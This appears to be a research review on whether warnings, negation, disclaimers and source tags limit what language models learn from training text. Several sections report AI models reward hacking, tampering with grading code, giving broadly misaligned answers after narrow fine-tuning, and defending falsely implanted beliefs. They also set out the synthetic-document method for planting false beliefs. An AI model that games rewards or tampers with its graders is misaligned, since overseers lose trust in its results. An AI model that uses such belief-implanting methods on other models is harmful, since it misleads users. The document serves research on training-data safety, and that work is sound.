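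After this training on PopQA questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer under negation in 96.6% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58.1%. On the five other benchmarks, the figure rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Its average score on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Simpler methods had worse side effects. Training the model directly on alternative answers achieved similar rates but left it relying on a few stock replies. Methods that mainly penalised the original answer often produced replies of the wrong kind. The new method helped little when the original answer was also the model's top-ranked answer. In those cases, the model changed its answer only 40.2% of the time, up from 34.2% before training.

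The large gain on benchmarks outside the training data is another sign that the model already had much of the ability it needed. It could also mean that the model learned to take odd questions literally, which would help on this test without improving comprehension much.

Models may benefit more from practice with some forms of negation than others. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) gave small models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. Training on words such as "unable" and "uncomfortable" raised the large version of BERT from 46.8% to 50.1% on a reading test about negation, while training on separate negation words, chiefly "not", raised it to 48.3%. The differences are small, but together with the results from Hasan and colleagues they suggest that a denial's wording can matter. A model might handle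 "this claim is untrue" better than "this claim is not true", at least when the sentence is in its prompt.

### Reading a denial and training on one

In nearly all of these experiments, the negation is in the prompt when the model answers. The process that Zhou and colleagues describe begins with attention heads copying "not" to the term it negates. A question about when the Halvern Bridge opened contains no "not" for those heads to copy, so a denial the model read in training can affect the answer only through what the model learned from it.

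In an early experiment, Kassner and Schütze trained a small BERT model from scratch on simple sentences about invented subjects. Half of the sentences were negated. Some subjects appeared only in negated sentences, and the model was tested on whether it could infer, for example, that a subject described as not bad is good. Others appeared only in affirmative sentences, and the model had to infer the negated ones. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had trained on, including the negated ones, but only about 20% of the new ones. It had memorised the denials without learning what followed from them. After Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

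That model was tiny by current standards, and a modern one would probably draw many more of these inferences. But a model that reads a denial correctly may still learn the denied claim from training on the same sentence.

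## What models learn from examples marked as bad practice

Programming guides often show insecure code with a warning not to use it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Enkhbayar tested whether such warnings affect the code a model writes after training on such examples.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and five sets of training text. One set presented insecure code as a correct solution. Another surrounded insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "BAD PRACTICE" and explained what to avoid. A third described the flaws in prose without showing any code, and a fourth mentioned them only indirectly, for instance in fiction about hacking or news about data breaches. The last contained only secure code. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into every set, so the material being tested made up only a small part of each. The models then answered new requests for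 code that handled databases, files or logins, where such flaws are common.

| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
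| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The paper gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, only that the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The rates for insecure code are all consistent with 30 outputs per condition, but the 12% in the last column isn't. If each condition had 30 outputs, the warning could have lowered the rate by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 14. The increase over the original model is much clearer, at 60 points, plus or minus about 20. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

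Enkhbayar worked alone, tested one kind of content, and submitted the paper to a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The paper reports no repeat training runs, and larger models might respond differently to warnings. The results are reasonable evidence that warnings didn't stop this model from reproducing insecure code, but weak evidence that the warnings had no effect.

### The model also reproduced the warnings

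Every output from the model trained on warnings contained a warning, including the 23% of outputs without insecure code. Someone who asked it for a database query would get code marked "DO NOT USE", and the code would usually be insecure.

This makes the main result harder to interpret. If a model had learned to write insecure code only after a warning, but began every answer with one, it would write insecure code just as often as a model that ignored the labels. Enkhbayar thinks the model learned that insecure code follows "DO NOT USE", which is closer to the first kind of learning. A researcher could distinguish the two by preventing the model from writing the warning and checking whether its code became secure, but Enkhbayar reports no such test.

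The warnings appeared in every output, which is also odd because most of the training text was clean code. Perhaps the clean code dealt with other tasks, so a request involving logins resembled the examples with warnings more than the clean ones. The model would then have learned to answer such requests with both a warning and a flaw.

The experiment also measured only what the model wrote, not what it believed. Enkhbayar didn't ask the model whether its code was insecure, and a model that marks its own code as unusable might have correctly answered that it was.

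### Features inside Gemma 2

To explain the result, Enkhbayar examined a different model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. One feature, which a public database associates with code execution, had a strength of 150–180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity behind insecure code without warnings, and it identified the insecure code with warnings with 100% confidence.

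Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents warning about a flaw and producing one in the same way. However, the model was writing insecure code in both cases, so any feature that responds to the code would be active in both. A model could show this overlap and still process the warning correctly, using other features. Zhou and colleagues' work on negation gives some reason to expect this, since their models registered "not" even when they answered wrongly.

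Testing thousands of features will turn up some that match insecure code by chance. Enkhbayar therefore compared each candidate with an artificial copy that had no connection to the outcome, and 11 of 47 candidates passed. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) had demonstrated this filter only on the sentiment of film reviews, in a model with 70 million parameters. The filter limits the number of false associations, but it can't show that a feature causes the model to write insecure code.

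The classifier also gave a score of 0.99 to secure outputs that started with code, and about 0.10 to insecure outputs that opened with a phrase like "Here is an example". Enkhbayar interprets this as a way for insecure outputs to evade detection. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognise how an answer begins, in which case its agreement on code with and without warnings means little.

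### Attempts to correct the behaviour

Enkhbayar next tried 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Telling the model to write secure code, act as a security expert or reason about security first had no effect. Telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%, while telling it that its training might be compromised lowered the rate to 0%. The starting rate of 7% is far below the 76.7% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With a starting rate of 7%, the security prompts could have lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

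Setting four of the identified features to zero while the model wrote left the rate at 88%. When the model was fine-tuned with those features held at zero, the rate fell to 0%, but the model's general coding ability declined modestly. Enkhbayar infers that the behaviour is spread across many features and that only further training can remove it. That may be right, though one of the prompts had apparently removed it too. The paper doesn't compare corrections for models trained with and without warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings made the behaviour easier or harder to correct.

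### Insecure code requested for teaching

Another way to frame a bad example is to give a good reason for writing it. This matters for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, models fine-tuned to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers built a control dataset with the same insecure replies, but the requests explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security.

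Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the teaching dataset wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without the explanation. Unlike those models, they didn't give misaligned answers to unrelated questions with the default prompt.

This result helps interpret Enkhbayar's experiment. In this experiment, the framing was in the user's request. Chat fine-tuning normally trains a model to write only the reply, so the models would not have learned to supply the teaching context themselves, yet they still wrote insecure code. But the dataset contained no secure replies to ordinary requests, so training didn't reward the models for distinguishing those requests from teaching ones. The bridge pages have the same limitation because they all carry a notice.

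The wider disposition hadn't disappeared completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and asked them eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. The researchers then put the same questions inside a message that discussed preparing materials for a class and stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. This time, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen.

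Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the message alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at 0.3%. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar with the short prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The trained models gave a small number of misaligned answers to it, and the original model gave none.

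A request for teaching examples marks the code as bad and also explains why a well-meaning assistant would write it. A "DO NOT USE" label only marks the code as bad, so it might do less to stop a model from learning to misbehave outside coding. Enkhbayar didn't test for such misbehaviour.

### Known flaws and new secrets

Neither experiment shows much about whether framing stops a model from learning something new. Llama wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its outputs before any fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1's pretraining data presumably contained many examples of the common flaws. Fine-tuning mostly changed how often the models used abilities they already had.

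Passwords make a better test because a model can't have learned them beforehand. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a 160-million-parameter model on passwords that appeared only in examples with the lowest possible reward. This discouraged the model from producing the passwords, but it still did so 13% more often than chance. The effect is small and came from a specially designed setup, but a low reward is a stronger signal than a warning because it directly affects the training objective.

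### Documents that describe bad conduct

Unlike the insecure code, Hu and colleagues' reward-hacking documents only described bad conduct. The first set portrayed Claude as prone to reward hacking and the second as free of it, but the second set didn't criticise reward hacking or warn against it. The comparison therefore shows the effect of reversing the claim about Claude, using much the same method that researchers use to implant factual claims.

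Words about reward hacking appeared at similar rates in both sets, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain their different effects. In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. But the first set didn't raise the rate in one of the larger models, and the second didn't lower it in the smallest.

Both sets also made the largest model reason more about how to earn reward. Such reasoning appeared in 0.5% of its responses before this training, 7.3% after the documents about a hacking Claude, and 2.2% after those about a Claude that never hacks. The second set made the model less likely to cheat, but Hu and colleagues think it increased this reasoning because some of its documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

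The framing clearly changed the models' disposition, but the documents contained no demonstrations, so the study can't show much about skill. In the closest thing to a skill test, models could tamper with the code that graded their programming answers. Models trained on the first set attempted this in 0.09% of cases, models trained on the second set in 0.01%, and models trained on neither set in 0.02%. The prompt described the weakness, so these attempts didn't require knowledge from the documents.

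More realistic training afterwards eliminated or nearly eliminated the tampering. However, a disposition that later training has suppressed can still affect what a model learns next. In another experiment, models trained to be helpful initially showed little reward-seeking reasoning, whichever documents they had seen. Hu and colleagues then rewarded them for hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the first set of documents showed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the others.

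Examples of bad conduct had a smaller effect in the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues. They added documents in which AI systems chose the bad action, and the model's share of bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents. On questions drawn from other material, it stayed at 40%. Once every model had received the same safety training, the one with the extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. This gives developers a reason to keep such examples, but the benefit depends on the later training.

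### When training later rewards the bad behaviour

Documents can change what a model says about bad behaviour without having the intended effect on what it later learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They hoped that a model with this view could learn to hack without becoming misaligned more widely. After training on the documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking even when challenged.

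The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat sooner than one that hadn't seen the documents and became more misaligned, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. When Jose and Stastny instead put a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the original model learned to cheat but showed about as little misalignment as models that never learned to cheat.

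Jose and Stastny had expected the faster learning, because the documents described the hacks as well as approving of them. They suspect that the documents also strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad character. Because the documents approved of the hacks, the experiment doesn't test warnings, and it covers only one model and one set of tasks. It shows that a model can repeat the intended message about bad behaviour even when the same documents make that behaviour easier to learn.

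Critical notes may work better when they link the bad behaviour to a specific context. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special research mode, marked with a newly invented token. In one document, a user describes possible signs of a heart attack, and the AI recommends rest and painkillers. A researcher's note then says that the answer is dangerous and that outside this mode the AI would send the user to emergency services.

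O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't seen the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the critical notes from that of the rest of the documents. The benefit also didn't appear reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the misalignment even without the token.

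## What models believe after training on false documents

To test whether a label stops a model from believing a claim, researchers need a reliable way to make a model believe the claim without the label. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains an existing model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the claim as true. Jose and Stastny used SDF to produce the model whose outputs described reward hacking favorably, but most SDF research concerns factual claims.

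### From an invented world to a trained model

SDF starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true. For the Halvern Bridge, the description might cover the opening ceremony on 12 March 1931, the engineer who designed the bridge and the ferry company it put out of business. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, call this the universe context. They turn it into training text in five steps:

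1. They reduce the universe context to a set of key facts, such as the opening date.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks.
3. For each type, the model proposes specific documents, perhaps a local newspaper's article on the bridge's anniversary.
4. The model writes several documents for each idea.
5. The model criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent.

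This process can produce a lot of text from a short description. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 paper, used SDF to change a model's behaviour. It started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. A model then wrote one to ten documents for each idea.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision increased belief less. Slocum and colleagues found that belief rose substantially when they edited poor documents to agree with the universe context or to state the claim more directly, but much less when they only made the documents more realistic.

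The training is ordinary next-token prediction. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short, meaningless tag at the start of each synthetic document and masked it. Without the tag and the web pages, models brought up the claim where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false account of how an ALS drug won approval mentioned the drug when a user asked for general advice about careers in healthcare policy.

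The tag and the web pages made such remarks much less common but had little effect on belief. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to volunteer the claim only after the tag. If so, marking every document changed when the model raised the claim, but the model still believed it when the marker was absent.

### The claims and the three measures of belief

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant. They sorted the claims by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicted them.

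| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect |

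They then measured belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested how the model uses the claim in related tasks, how well the claim holds up when challenged, and how the model represents it internally.

#### Use in related tasks

One egregious claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model would apply it, the researchers asked the model for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of bakeries' spending on equipment maintenance. The claim affects the estimate only indirectly, through the faster wear on hotter ovens. Another language model classified each answer as consistent with the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

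Models trained with SDF usually applied the implanted claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false. One model had learned an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. It recommended psychology courses when asked how to redesign a finance degree, and cited the theory's fictional discoverer. But a model that only had the theory in its prompt gave nearly the same answer, so applying a claim is weak evidence of believing it.

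The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the universe context instead, the models did about as well on direct questions but substantially worse on indirect ones. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could answer questions about invented people only after training on texts that described them in varied wordings.

#### Resistance to challenge

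For the second measure, a separate model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model trained on the Kansas claim defended its false account throughout, using details from the universe context. The model with the same claim in its prompt eventually conceded that its account was inconsistent. When shown a passage containing the false result and asked what was wrong with it, the trained model failed to identify the error.

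More reasoning did little to reduce belief in false claims either. The researchers implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Belief didn't fall consistently as the reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens, and the model changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. Many current models reason at far greater length, and developers could train them to question their own knowledge, so this result may not last.

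The models could also have been pretending to believe the claims. To test this, the researchers created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend the claim was true often abandoned it in these situations. Models trained with SDF kept to the claim much more often when it was subtle or concerned an event before the knowledge cutoff.

#### Internal representation

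The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements about ordinary facts and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious category, it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But the probe made the same error on claims supplied in a prompt.

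In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This time they trained the probe on implanted claims as well as ordinary facts, then tested it on a topic left out of its training data. The probe identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

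Detecting a claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, so the probe may have picked up on their style.

Sutradhar and Roger found similar signs of belief with a different method. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model discussed a claim. When a model discussed the claim it had trained on, these words appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts. They appeared more strongly for false claims it hadn't trained on, so training hadn't simply removed the model's ability to recognize false claims.

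### Plausible claims are easier to implant

Models believed the egregious claims much less consistently. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the false law in calculations but rejected it when they presented the true and false accounts side by side. A single belief rate can therefore hide this inconsistency, because a model's answer depends on whether the question invites it to compare the claim with what it already knows.

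Before synthetic document finetuning (SDF), Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted belief after training fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility predicted belief less well.

In tests with 500 to 40,000 documents, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, the models showed high belief in subtle claims and events before the cutoff when asked directly, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using a larger set. For one egregious claim, about a supposed habit among programmers, belief was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents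 but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

Very few hoaxes are repeated that often, so these experiments are more informative about widely repeated falsehoods than about an error on a single web page.

In tests of synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, also strongly believed implanted claims after training on invented conversations instead of documents.

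### Effects on other beliefs

If a model believes a claim, its beliefs about what follows from that claim should change too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test this in two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, after SDF on egregious claims. For the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, the probe's average probability in the larger model rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The probe's probability also rose by 0.16 for statements that would follow from the claim and fell by 0.26 for their negations. Learning only which words occur together would probably not move the two in opposite directions.

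The claim about baking cakes didn't affect belief in its consequences in the same way. In the larger model, the probability of the claim itself rose by 0.38, but the probabilities of its consequences and their negations barely changed. In the smaller model, the probability of the consequences rose by 0.27. With only three claims and 20 statements in each group, these differences don't establish a clear rule about model size.

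SDF also made true and false statements on unrelated subjects harder for the probe to separate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average probabilities for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematical problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change in the kind of text could explain some of the effect.

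Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem when they asked models whether things like Hogwarts, or a made-up river, were real or fictional. Their single-claim models had lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, although scores on three general tests hardly changed. If this also happens when documents are framed as fiction, the training could weaken the distinction that the framing depends on.

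### The credibility of the source

People tend to discount claims from sources they don't trust, and earlier research suggested that language models can learn to do the same. To test this, Slocum and colleagues edited their finished documents. One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and signs of authority. Belief was about the same in every version.

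A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, and this did lower belief on some tests. Belief fell most clearly when the model had to compare detailed accounts of the true and false claims. The edit also made many documents more generic, so the loss of technical detail may have mattered more than the loss of authority.

None of these versions used a source that the model had reason to distrust. An invented professor at an invented university can sound respectable, and a document with no named source doesn't look like a known hoax. The experiment shows that prestige added little to belief, but it didn't test whether a model would discount the Halvern Bridge's opening date if the documents attributed it to a notorious website.

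All the sources within each version also supported the same claim, so training did not reward the model for distinguishing reputable documents from dubious ones.

### Warning the model after training

Slocum and colleagues found that warning a model after training only slightly reduced its false beliefs. They told the model in the system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on the Kansas claim still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". When the claim appeared only in the prompt, the same message led the model to give the true result.

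The warning didn't name the false claim, and models trained with the tag and web pages could almost never identify it when asked directly. Models trained without these precautions sometimes named it, but about equally often whether the researchers described the new information as true or false. They had apparently noticed what they had been trained on without recognising that it was wrong.

The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF before implanting the claims, and it believed them as readily as a model without that training.

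More specific corrections worked better. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the false claim fell substantially. But search results supporting the claim also easily persuaded the original model. The researchers therefore attribute much of the correction to a general tendency to follow authoritative text in the prompt, which doesn't require the model to recognise its implanted belief as an error.

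Neither the source experiment nor the later warning experiment tests what happens when the training documents themselves deny the claim. A document with a changed source still endorses it, and the system prompt warning is added after the model has learned the claim.

### Disclaimers in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues tested such disclaimers in a separate experiment. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document, saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. The text below the notice still presented the claim as fact.

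Both disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice that called each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan" had much the same effect, as did disclaimers in either the user's message or the assistant's reply in invented conversations.

The model could understand these disclaimers. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. This is direct evidence that a model can recognise that a document is false when reading it and still come to believe its claims after training on it.

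As with the bridge pages that all carry a notice, the training loss did not push the model to limit the claim to text that follows a disclaimer. But when the claim was egregious, the model already had strong knowledge that contradicted it, and the disclaimer may have helped preserve that knowledge. The Halvern Bridge's opening date is closer to a plausible claim because the model has learned no other date for it. A hoax notice on every page would therefore probably do little to stop the model from believing the date.

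These disclaimers were still a fairly weak form of denial, because they appeared only once, above about 500 tokens of text designed to reinforce the claim. A real article debunking a hoax might challenge it in every paragraph, explain how it began and give the correct date. The experiment also didn't put "not" into the sentences that stated the claim, so its results can't settle what models learn from negation.

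An informal trial posted on a web forum in 2026 gives little reason to prefer a fictional frame to a plain denial. In the trial, a flat statement that the document was false had little effect, while attributing the text to a known fiction writer or adding an expert's denial reduced belief considerably. But the trial used only one claim, and its author later conceded that the effect came largely from differences in phrasing or from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

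### Training the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false beliefs by training the model on invented conversations that each began with a system prompt. The prompt set out the false account, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies supported the claim as before. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked about the claims, the model did not believe them, even the plausible ones.

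The result depended on the format. A similar instruction above ordinary documents completely prevented belief in egregious claims. For other claims, it substantially lowered belief when the model had to compare the true and false accounts, but it didn't prevent belief across all the tests.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to learn the false replies as part of a role, without changing how it normally answers. They didn't test this directly. Another possible explanation, which Tan and colleagues gave for their Spanish experiment, is that the prompt had already made the replies unsurprising.

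Including the false account in the input can't be enough by itself, because the longer disclaimer also summarized it. The instruction to pretend gives the assistant a reason to repeat a claim it knows is false, whereas a disclaimer above an ordinary document doesn't, and the text that follows continues as though the disclaimer weren't there.

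## Experiments in which a marker changes what is learned

Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer above every document about a claim, so treating labelled text differently did not help a model in training. Other researchers have built training sets in which a marker is informative, for example because statements that carry it usually agree with the rest of the data. These experiments are the best evidence that a label can reduce what a model learns from a text.

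### Tags that prove reliable or unreliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn that one source is usually right and another usually wrong, then apply this to new statements. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. Short definitions linked each alias to a person, and each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of six characters, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. With made-up tags, the training text looks like this:

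| Stage | Definition | Separate questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen. (True of Cleopatra) |
| 1 | plomak abc Socrates | When was abc born? 19th century. (False of Socrates) |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | plomak qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, learning that xyz is Cleopatra helps a model predict the answers about xyz, while learning that abc is Socrates makes the answers about abc harder to predict. The second stage contains only new definitions. Afterwards, the researchers asked what qwe did, and a model that had learned qwe's definition would answer "a scientist".

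They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 4,000 well-known people. In the first stage, each tag introduced 1,000 people, with five training questions about each. In the second stage, each tag introduced 320 more. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and assignments of people.

After the second stage, the model's answers matched the new definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and show their sizes only in graphs. They named the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though the training procedure was not designed to do this. The second stage had no questions, so making more use of the reliable definitions did not reduce the loss there. The model had learned something general about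 the tags and applied it to new statements, as a capable model might do with disclaimers.

The smallest Pythia model to show a noticeable effect had 1 billion parameters, and the effect was stronger in larger ones. Larger models know more facts, and a model can learn about the tags in the first stage only if it already knows facts such as roughly when Socrates lived. Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also showed the effect. So did a tiny model trained from scratch on definitions of numbers, though only weakly. All these models are small by current standards, so the experiment can't confirm that the effect is stronger in current models, though the trend gives some reason to expect it.

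### Where the tags fell short

The misleading definitions affected the model's answers, even though five training answers about each person contradicted them. After the first stage, the model did slightly worse on new questions about people with a misleading definition than about people with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the definitions had this effect simply because the alias and the name appeared together.

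In a more direct test, the researchers asked the model for the name of the person behind each alias. The gap between the two tags was larger here, but the model did best on definitions with a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. The researchers couldn't explain this. When they trained a model on both stages at once, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, which is what a disclaimer would need to do, but this doesn't explain why the model did worse with the reliable tag than with an unfamiliar one.

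The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A label that works this way would also reduce how much a model learns from true statements that carry it.

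The position of the tag mattered, as the form of the training loss would suggest. The tag had a clear effect when it came before the person's name. When it came at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", it had no effect for questions about names and only a weak effect for other questions.

In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained a model on definitions that used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" instead of the random tags. When asked for names, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. But the "is" statements had no advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. This result, which the paper gives in a footnote without figures, suggests that negation can weaken the link between two names without reliably changing what the model infers from that link.

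### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, based on gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters to predict that text better. If a definition and a question about the same person have similar gradients, a training step on the definition also improves the model's answer to the question. The first stage of training may make these gradients more similar when the definition has the reliable tag.

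To check, they measured gradients for the second-stage people before the model had trained on any of their definitions. The gradients for definitions and questions did indeed point in more similar directions under the reliable tag. The distance between them was no smaller, though, and may have been greater, perhaps because the gradients under the reliable tag were larger.

One theory of why training would favour such a point is that training on small batches tends to lead models towards parameters where the gradients of different examples agree. This tendency should weaken as batches grow. The effect of the tags did weaken with larger batches, and it practically disappeared when each batch contained the whole dataset. However, models trained on large batches also performed worse in general, so this doesn't establish the cause.

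The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tags, then learn in the first stage to draw on the reliable ones when answering questions. It would store new definitions the same way as earlier ones with the same tag. If so, the model's internal activity while it processes a question might reveal which tag the definition had carried. The researchers trained a probe to detect the tag from this activity, which failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

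The failed probe makes it unlikely that the model recalls the tag and then uses it to determine whether to apply the definition. The model could still have learned to retrieve definitions only from the reliable store, without detecting that one exists elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible because one concerns how training produces the effect and the other concerns how the network implements it.

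### Sources that agree with other text

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with tags that look more like real sources. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two conflicting sets of facts. Some biographies began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The names came from two groups, A and B.

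For some of the people, the training data also included biographies that didn't name a newspaper and that supported one version or the other. For the rest, it included only one biography from each group, and the researchers checked which of the two versions the model assigned a higher probability. The probabilities were almost equal when the additional biographies had supported the two groups equally, but group A's version was more probable when they had mostly supported group A. The model even learned to distinguish volumes of a single publication numbered below 1,000 from those numbered above, which it couldn't do by memorising names.

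Models also have preferences from pretraining. Without any such support, Llama 2 preferred facts written in newspaper style to conflicting facts written in novel style in 63.9% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text to badly spelled text in 59.5%. Adding text that supported the newspaper and novel styles equally removed the preference for newspaper style, and supporting the novel style nine to one reversed it. Li and colleagues conclude that models favour features that indicate agreement with the majority of their training data.

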